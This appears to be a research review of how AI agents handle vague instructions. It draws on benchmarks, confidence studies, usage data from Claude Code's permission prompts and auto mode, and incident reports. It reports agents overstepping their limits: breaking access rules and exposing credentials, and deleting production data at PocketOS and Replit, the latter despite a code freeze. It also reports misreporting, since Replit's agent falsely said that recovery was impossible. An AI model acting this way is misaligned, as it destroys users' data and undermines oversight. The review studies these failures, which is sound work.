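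How often agents exceeded the scope of the request also depended on the type of job. They did so in 14.4% of runs on jobs such as closing an issue in a tracker, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. Closing an issue changes only that issue, while silencing an alert may mean editing settings that many alerts share, so an agent can understand exactly which alert the user means and still silence others.

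The models in this study are mostly small and inexpensive, and a stronger model might search more carefully before acting. But it still couldn't tell which branch the user meant if nothing in the repository indicated it.

### Removing a detail and letting the agent ask

Unlike Ji and colleagues, who only recorded agents' questions, Pu and colleagues answered them, so they could measure how much of the performance lost to missing details agents can recover by asking. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed one or two details from each. To choose the details, they had a model score how much the result depended on each one and how easily an agent could guess it. For example, one task tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The rewritten version doesn't mention a calculation, but it still requests a spreadsheet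 with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings", so an agent could probably infer what to do.

To find out which omissions matter, the researchers ran agents on the rewritten tasks. They called an omission outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agents reliably succeeded. Agents attempted the finished benchmark's 285 tasks both with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, which had access to the original task. The simulated user answered questions about the missing details and told the agent to use its judgment on everything else.

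On 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can use a range of connected services, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% with complete instructions and 47% when details were left out. Giving it a tool for asking questions raised the latter score to 78%. These scores count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, so the success rate for a single attempt is likely lower. The 100% was expected because Pu and colleagues had kept only tasks that Opus and two other models could solve.

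| Type of omission | Tasks | Opus 4.5, complete instructions | Detail removed | Detail removed, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 100% | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The 47% is an average over this mixture, which the researchers chose. They included half of the tasks because agents had always failed them in the trials. With only benign omissions, the score would have fallen by 10 points instead of 53. The first row is more informative because it shows that when the missing detail matters, guessing nearly always fails and asking usually works. Opus still failed 30% of those tasks with a cooperative user available.

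The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On office tasks in a simulated company, Opus's score rose only about 7 points, from 31.8%. On software repairs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score with complete instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not improve.

How often the models asked ranged from none of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts at software repairs to 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts on MCP-Atlas. The same model's rate could also differ widely between sets of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of attempts on MCP-Atlas and 79% on the office tasks, but only 11% on the repairs. It may have been relying on the code for the missing details, and it scored highest on the repairs when none of the models could ask.

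Asking more questions didn't always help. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in nearly every attempt and averaged 1.7 each time, compared with 1.1 for Sonnet. Another model, acting as judge, found needless questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked anything.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when told not to guess and that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer. It asked 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The ability to ask raised its partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so the 142 extra questions added about 9 points. It also asked more about outcome-critical omissions than benign ones, which suggests that it could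 partly distinguish which details mattered.

### Missing goals, missing inputs and missing rules

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores task completion and rule-breaking separately, because an agent can finish a task and still break a rule. It adapts 48 tasks, including scheduling a meeting and setting permissions on a shared directory, and has seven versions of each. One version gives complete instructions. In the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Context means the information needed to do the work, such as which source to use, and constraints are limits on what the agent may do or open.

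The study tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses. With three attempts per version, there were 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and obeyed the original constraints.

| Instructions | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
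| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The success rate fell from 76.5% to between 0% and 33.7%, but the agents failed in different ways. When the goal or context was unclear, they mostly left the task unfinished without breaking any rules. Unclear context also made them process about 60% more tokens, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources. These failures waste time and money, but the user can see that the work isn't done.

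When the constraints were unclear, agents finished tasks about as often as they did with complete instructions, but they broke rules in the process. A user may never notice the violations. In one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a website traffic report twelve times, in two harnesses, with either complete instructions or ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had broken the task's access rules in five of the runs.

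#### Were the scores fair?

Huang and colleagues scored agents on rules the agents had not been given, so the 0% for missing constraints needs careful interpretation. In the complete version of the meeting task, the agent must not open "validation packets", and the tool's description includes a warning that it exposes protected credentials. The version with missing constraints removes the ban and the warning, and instructs the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet was following its instructions. The guide for writing task versions allowed similar invitations in other tasks, so the 0% partly measures how well agents follow a misleading instruction.

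The result is still evidence of what can happen when a user forgets to mention a rule, and the credentials are just as exposed whoever is to blame. It is much weaker evidence that agents make reckless assumptions, since even a careful person might have opened a packet with that description. The ambiguous version is a somewhat fairer test because the request still forbids opening material that is clearly secret. Agents obeyed the constraints in fewer than half of those runs, though here too the tool's description presented the packet as part of the final submission.

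The other problem is that the agents' questions got no reply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol sensibly asked which company's transactions it should look for and where it should save the result, but it couldn't do the job without an answer. Asking therefore looks as bad as giving up in the success rates.

Huang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how often agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. They replace the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This raises the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints are missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. They assume that the user supplies everything the agent lacks, and they ignore any rule the agent broke before asking, so the estimate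 is generous.

Unanswered questions account for only part of the unfinished work. In 112 runs with a missing goal, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness broke no rules but didn't finish. It asked for more information in 55 of those runs but not in the other 57.

UnderSpecBench largely avoids this problem, since an agent that stops to ask doesn't overstep. Pu and colleagues avoid it by supplying a user who answers the agent's questions, so their results are better evidence of what asking can achieve. AM-Bench shows more clearly which gaps in the instructions agents fail to ask about.

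### Is vague wording worse than none?

Pu and colleagues note that vague wording can mislead agents more than an omission does. One of their tasks asks for a spreadsheet with every value "horizontally centered". Deleting that detail leaves "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which is odd enough to make a reader suspect that something is missing. Replacing it with the vaguer "centered" leaves an instruction that looks complete. Across about 230 rewritten office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% after a deletion and 19.2% after a vague replacement.

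Huang and colleagues found the reverse. Success was lower with missing information than with ambiguous information for goals, context and constraints alike.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Pu and colleagues think an omission may help because an agent is more likely to notice it and ask. They don't report how often Gemini asked in this comparison, but the AM-Bench figures support the idea for goals, where agents asked in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing and 13.2% when it was ambiguous. Nobody answered those questions, so asking didn't raise the success rate. In the estimate that assumes answers, the order reverses, with 36.6% success for missing goals and 31.6% for ambiguous ones.

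Even in that estimate, agents do worse when context is missing than when it is ambiguous, at 29.1% against 34.4%. This may be because the versions with missing context leave out more. In a sales report task, for example, the ambiguous version doesn't specify which source to trust, while the missing version also omits how to submit the result. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, deleted or blurred the same detail.

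The results differ for constraints because a missing constraint is hard to notice. A request without a goal is obviously incomplete, but a request to schedule a meeting looks normal without a list of files the agent mustn't open. Agents asked about constraints in about 5% of runs, both when the constraints were ambiguous and when they were missing. If the user forgets to mention a limit, something else has to prompt the agent to respect it, such as a warning on the tool or a stop built into the harness.

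### Agents' forecasts of their own success

An agent could avoid some of these failures if it knew when it was likely to be wrong. Two studies tested whether programming agents know this, using ordinary tasks with no information removed. The studies therefore measure agents' doubt about their own work rather than about what the user meant.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software repairs. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished repair.

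| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The models' confidence fell during the work by about as much for repairs that succeeded as for those that failed, so the drop was not a useful warning of failure. After the repair, all three models were far too confident, and their forecasts barely distinguished successful repairs from failed ones. GPT-5.2-Codex gave a successful repair a higher forecast than a failed one 58% of the time, Opus 55% and Gemini 51%, where chance is 50%.

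The forecasts made before any work began were slightly better at this for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible repair makes the model more confident. In one case, the model first gave the repair a 45% chance of success because it depended on a technical name the model couldn't look up. The model raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a neat piece of code, but the repair failed.

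Asking the model to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the repair was correct, reduced the overconfidence. On a one-line repair to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave 25%. That repair also failed. Over all the tasks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus, while the average price of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the forecasts fell equally for good and bad repairs, and a simple statistical correction of the original forecasts reduced the error to 0.01. For Opus and Gemini, the forecasts fell more for bad repairs, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance.

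Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also tested what models do with their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn a dollar if it succeeded or lose a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50% chance of solving. On average, a model that accepted every contract would earn nothing, while one that always knew which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

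All the models overestimated their chances of success, and kept doing so after seeing their own failures. GPT-4.1 accepted contracts at almost the same rate throughout and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose mainly because it accepted fewer. It became no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts. This suggests that an agent applying the earlier decision rule may weigh risks sensibly and still go wrong because it overestimates its chance of success. If an agent estimates that chance at 77% when it is really 22%, it puts the risk of failure at 23% instead of 78%. It will therefore value any check that could prevent the failure at less than a third of what the check is worth.

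In a further experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a forecast after every step of a software repair. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The studies used different models and tasks, but it may matter more that Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned a separate copy and prompted it to look for signs of confusion.

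### The harness, the prompt and the training

Huang and colleagues report that how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, but this result depends on one harness, NullClaw. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The standard deviation of the average asking rates was 7.4 points across the four harnesses and 3.9 across the five models. Without NullClaw, it is 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models, so the models differ more.

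The choice of harness can still greatly change how often a model asks questions. With incomplete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw. Part of this gap may arise because the model works poorly with OpenClaw, where it succeeded only 35% of the time even with complete instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4% of runs) than in NullClaw (10.5%), so neither harness makes every model ask more.

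Ji and colleagues' results also show both influences. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both of its harnesses, while Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. In OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini was more likely to stop after writing a plan, which leaves the user with neither a result nor a question. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it, but they haven't tested this by adding the same tool to OpenCode.

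DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same training in NullClaw as in OpenClaw, and Sonnet 4.5 has the same training whether its user is a waiting supervisor or a busy executive. Since each model asked more often in one setting than in the other, training alone can't determine how often an agent asks. It may still set a default that the harness and prompt shift, and it may determine how strongly a model reacts to each.

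The tests contain almost no other evidence about training, because all of them used finished models. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completing tasks encourages them to act when they should stop, and they recommend rewarding agents for asking about unclear targets instead, but they didn't train a model to check either point. The reward they describe is also closer to a correctness reward than to raters' preferences, so even if they are right, helpfulness training might not be responsible. The inflated forecasts are equally hard to attribute, because in the training experiments both biased reward models and correctness rewards led to overstated confidence.

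A direct test would run versions of one model from successive stages of training, such as those of Tülu 3, in the same harness on the same vague instructions. The results would be harder to interpret than those of the equivalent test with questions and answers. A model straight from pretraining can't reliably use tools, so it would delete fewer wrong branches only because it would delete fewer branches overall. Researchers would have to limit the comparison to tasks that every version can complete when the instructions are clear, and few tasks may be easy enough for the earliest version.

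## Evidence from real use: whether models ask and whether people check

A model can catch its own wrong assumption by asking before it goes ahead, or the person can spot the mistake in the answer, the plan or the command. Benchmarks provide little evidence of how well these safeguards work in practice, because researchers write the vague requests and often also simulate the users. Conversation logs, usage data and experiments with people provide better evidence. They also show that the two safeguards are linked, since people decide what to check partly by how sure the model sounds.

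### Questions in conversation logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted how often each side tries to clear up a misunderstanding. They took about 55,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users share their logs in return for free access to OpenAI models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, a dataset in which one person plays the assistant and another the user. They used GPT-4o-mini to label every turn.

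| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| User's follow-up questions for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct the assistant or reword a request | about 23% | about 7% |

The paper's best-known finding is that models are three times less likely than humans to clarify. The humans in that comparison are the models' users, who may have a long answer to puzzle over, while the assistant usually has a short request. People who played the assistant clarified in 2% of their turns, the same as the models. The threefold difference is therefore not evidence that models ask less than a person would in their place. The matching rates don't prove that models ask as often as they should, because the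 conversations covered different tasks, and Shaikh and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between the datasets.

The other rows are better evidence of a shortfall. For every ten questions from users, human assistants asked about six follow-up questions, while models asked fewer than one. Models tended to write more instead. If someone asks for a story, a model might reply with advice on planning a story and then a sample story. This resembles listing the readings, but the model doesn't mention that there are two, so the user has to find the part they wanted. Users also had to correct or reword their requests much more often with a model than with a human assistant. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with the user correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

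The first row is approximate. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own on 108 messages, only seven of which were clarifications, and its F1 score for clarifications was 0.67. The researchers also initially disagreed with each other, mostly about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

Users were more likely to correct or reword a request if they had just done so. On WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a correction or rewording was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% straight after an earlier one. On Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as early failures compounding. However, a difficult or badly described task would also produce several corrections in a row, even if the first didn't influence the second.

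They then built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the request alone whether the user would go on to correct, clarify, follow up or do none of these, and kept the requests for which its predictions were right and most confident. Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked no question on 96% of the requests that needed none. On the requests that did need a question, they asked the right kind 2% of the time. Their average score was 23%, and a model that never asked anything would have scored 24%.

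Some of those requests, such as a piece of code with no instruction, clearly need a clarifying question. But the test also counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that the model should clarify, although a list of common causes is a reasonable first answer. The test shows that these models, all now old, hardly ever opened with a question, but it overstates how often that was a mistake.

Shaikh and colleagues doubt that later training is the only reason. They cite Hewitt and others, who found that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because pretraining text contains many examples of instructions being followed.

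### How often an agent stops to ask

Newer data on an agent looks more favourable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

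Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping. The most common was offering the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%, asking for missing credentials or access for 12%, and seeking approval before an action for 11%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

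The 13% is a share of stops, so it doesn't measure how often Claude Code asks about vague requests. It could have asked about nearly all of them or very few, and the figure might be the same. Measuring how often it guesses would require a count of the vague requests it acted on without asking, which Anthropic doesn't report. More questions on complex tasks could mean that the agent detects its own uncertainty, or only that long tasks contain more decisions.

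Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It had Claude classify the sessions, and for privacy reasons its staff could not read the conversations. The company acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan first, may affect the results. Nearly all of the work was programming, where a user can check the result by running tests.

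Anthropic says in the report that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. However, it didn't publish a comparison with a version of Claude that lacked this training, so the training's effect is unknown.

In the same data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic thinks interruptions rose because experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

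### Whether people check a confident answer

Zhou and colleagues, who traced models' reluctance to hedge to raters' choices, also tested how this reluctance affects users. They had 25 people play a game with an imaginary AI called Marvin. Each player saw 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each followed by only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". The player then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. Players had little except the wording to base this choice on, because they saw no answer and probably didn't know the capital.

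They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the wording was emphatic, 86% when it was plain and 10% when it was hedged. Models make plain statements by default, so most of their answers are worded in a way that discourages checking.

The 10% applies to strong hedges, most of which contained "maybe". Only 4% of players relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 44% relied on the milder "I think it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 64% on "I believe it's". With 25 players, each accounts for four percentage points, so the exact order means little. But a developer who trained a model to add "I think" to its doubtful answers couldn't count on users to check them.

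In the second part of the study, three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds each. This time, participants saw Marvin's full answers and found out after each round whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead earned nothing.

| Marvin's wording | Correct choices in the affected early rounds | Correct choices in the later rounds |
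|---|---|---|
| Five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Five hedged right answers in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

Players whose Marvin always matched its wording to its accuracy chose correctly 97% of the time over the whole game. Those who had first played with an underconfident Marvin recovered fully once its wording became accurate, but those who had first played with an overconfident one did not, even after 30 rounds of accurate wording.

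In the early rounds with the overconfident Marvin, players relied on 81% of its emphatic answers, of which only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but under the game's rules, relying on these answers was the better strategy. Relying on an emphatic answer gained $0.66 - 0.34 = 0.32$ points on average, and looking it up gained zero. Looking up every emphatic answer would have scored better only if a mistake had lost about twice as many points as a right answer gained. The later rounds are stronger evidence of harm, because the players' judgement remained worse after the wording had become reliable.

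These were small groups of Americans playing a trivia game, and their pay didn't depend on their scores. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying, but this may also have excluded some who were trying and misjudged Marvin.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In the study, 301 people saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Their confidence was measured from their token probabilities, which users don't normally see.

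Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely people's confidence in the model does. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The study found both gaps. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Steyvers calls this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" in UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

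Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about equally, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that does better on everyday questions would overestimate its accuracy on these. But the choice of questions can't explain the effect of length or of the remedy they tried. Both gaps narrowed when the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's confidence, such as an admission of doubt when that confidence was low.

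Such wording can help users only as far as the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of this on realistic factual questions. In most of them, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one between 70% and 85% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean withholding more than half of its right ones. A user who looked up every doubtful answer would similarly spend much of the time confirming right ones.

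### When advice makes people too sure

A confidence figure that is too high can be worse than no figure. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on yes-or-no reasoning problems, generated so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. All five overestimated their accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and 60 for GPT-3.5. People who were given a sample of the problems expected to get 70% right and got 66%.

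When people felt completely certain, they were right 81% of the time, which made them about as overconfident as GPT-4o at the same confidence level. They became less overconfident as their doubt grew, and at 50% confidence they were slightly underconfident. But most of the models became more overconfident as their stated confidence fell, because their accuracy fell faster.

In a second experiment, people answered a problem, saw the answer of one of the three most accurate models and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its stated confidence.

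Showing the model's confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy. When that confidence was between 80% and 90%, which was a sign of doubt for these models, the advice didn't improve people's answers but still made them more sure. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change came from people who were initially unsure and would otherwise have had the most reason to check.

This seems to contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who improved people's judgement by revealing the model's confidence. The results probably differ because Steyvers and colleagues put the model's token probabilities into words, while Sun and colleagues showed people the inflated numbers that the models stated. Zhou and colleagues' accurate Marvin hedged only when its answer was wrong, which makes its hedges more reliable than any real model's.

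All three studies concern doubt about facts. Someone who reads "Scarlett Johansson voiced the snake" can't tell from the wording how sure the model is. But they know which film they meant, and may notice if the model answered about the other one. People could therefore be better at catching a misread question than a false answer, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Approving an agent's actions

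With an agent, checking often means approving a command. Claude Code by default asked the user before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The widely repeated figure that users accept 93% of these prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives no sample size or time period. Anthropic attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite the figure as a sign of pressure to reduce confirmations.

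Anthropic responded by adding auto mode, in which another model reviews the riskier actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised. Auto mode was optional at first, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would use it by default from 14 August 2026. It also gave a newer approval rate of 97%.

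A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful user might reject those 10 and another 20 for other reasons, and a careless user might reject 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user lets through nearly all of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

To tell the two kinds of user apart, someone has to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a programming study and replace one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

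The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of them even early on. They were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so a bad command couldn't harm them. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. The experiment shows that people can click through prompts with almost no checking, but it doesn't show how often developers do so on real projects.

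Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off, which stops the prompts from appearing. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the change, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code submissions.

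Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the rejected plans must be matters of taste, so the gap doesn't only reflect how much attention users pay. Wrong assumptions are also easier to catch in a plan. A user who reads "Delete the old tables in the test environment" can see that the agent took "staging" to mean the test environment, whereas a command with a table name in it may look correct to someone who isn't thinking about the other meaning.

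Auto mode doesn't remove that problem, because the reviewing model has to interpret the same request. An early version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't necessarily give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Edits to files inside the project skip this review, so an agent that misunderstands which feature to change can rewrite the wrong one without being blocked or prompting the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

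## Reported incidents in which agents acted on a wrong assumption

An agent's wrong assumption can cause data loss if neither the agent nor the user catches it. Ji and colleagues cite several reports of such losses as motivation for UnderSpecBench. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live production database, and Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live production database of the company PocketOS.

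Incident reports can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. People also delete the wrong data without agents, as in the 2017 deletion of GitLab's production database, on which Ji and colleagues based some of their test tasks. But a detailed report can show which check was missing and what allowed the agent to act.

### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on Friday 24 April in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment when it found login credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway,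 though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent got the necessary access from a token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he didn't know that it also gave full control over the company's Railway account, including the power to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained both production data and its own backups, so the agent deleted both in nine seconds. Crane doesn't say whether he had let Cursor run commands without approval, so it's unclear whether anyone had a chance to stop the request.

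The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that the data was eventually recovered. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore it within an hour of engaging with Crane's posts. If Crane's timeline is right, that hour began more than a day after the deletion. Tom's Hardware reported that the incident had wiped out months of data, which is worse than the final outcome.

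### Replit

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software business leaders, spent about nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent. He declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should stop making changes. A standing rule in the project files read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to a message from the agent quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. The agent still ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable.

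The freeze was only a written instruction to the agent. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, writes that Replit had no way to enforce one. Replit also used the same database for testing and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so any command the agent ran while building the app could reach the live records. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin posted on 20 July that nobody could enforce a freeze in such tools, and that the agent broke another one seconds later.

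After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which may explain why it didn't know the answer but not why it gave one so confidently. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

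### Gemini CLI

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who describes himself as a non-developer, asked Gemini CLI to move the files from one of his coding folders, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. Gemini CLI is an agent that works through typed commands on the user's computer. It tried to create a new folder for the files. The command failed, but the agent continued as though the folder existed. The moves then overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.

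Moving files can destroy them because some commands for moving a file also rename it. If someone moves "a.txt" to "archive" and no folder has that name, the computer may rename the file "archive". Moving "b.txt" to "archive" then replaces the first file, and each further move replaces the one before it until only the last file is left. Gupta's attempts to reverse the moves failed. The database entry lists only one news report, and the account relies on what Gupta published, so this incident has less independent support than the Replit case.

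### Were the instructions ambiguous?

None of these three is a clear example of an ambiguous request.

| Case | What the instructions left open | What the agent apparently assumed | Check that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | What to do about mismatched credentials | The volume affected only staging | Looking up what used the volume, or asking Crane |
| Replit | Nothing relevant, since they forbade changes | Possibly that empty query results meant an empty database | Finding out which database it was connected to and counting the records |
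| Gemini CLI | Nothing that affected the outcome | The new folder existed | Listing the folder before moving anything |

In the Replit case, the agent broke a clear rule in the project files. The check in the table could have revealed the live data, but the agent should have asked for permission whatever it found. SaaStr says that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the warnings just after describing a different fault, the agent's creation of 4,000 records of fictional people, so some of the warnings may not have concerned the freeze.

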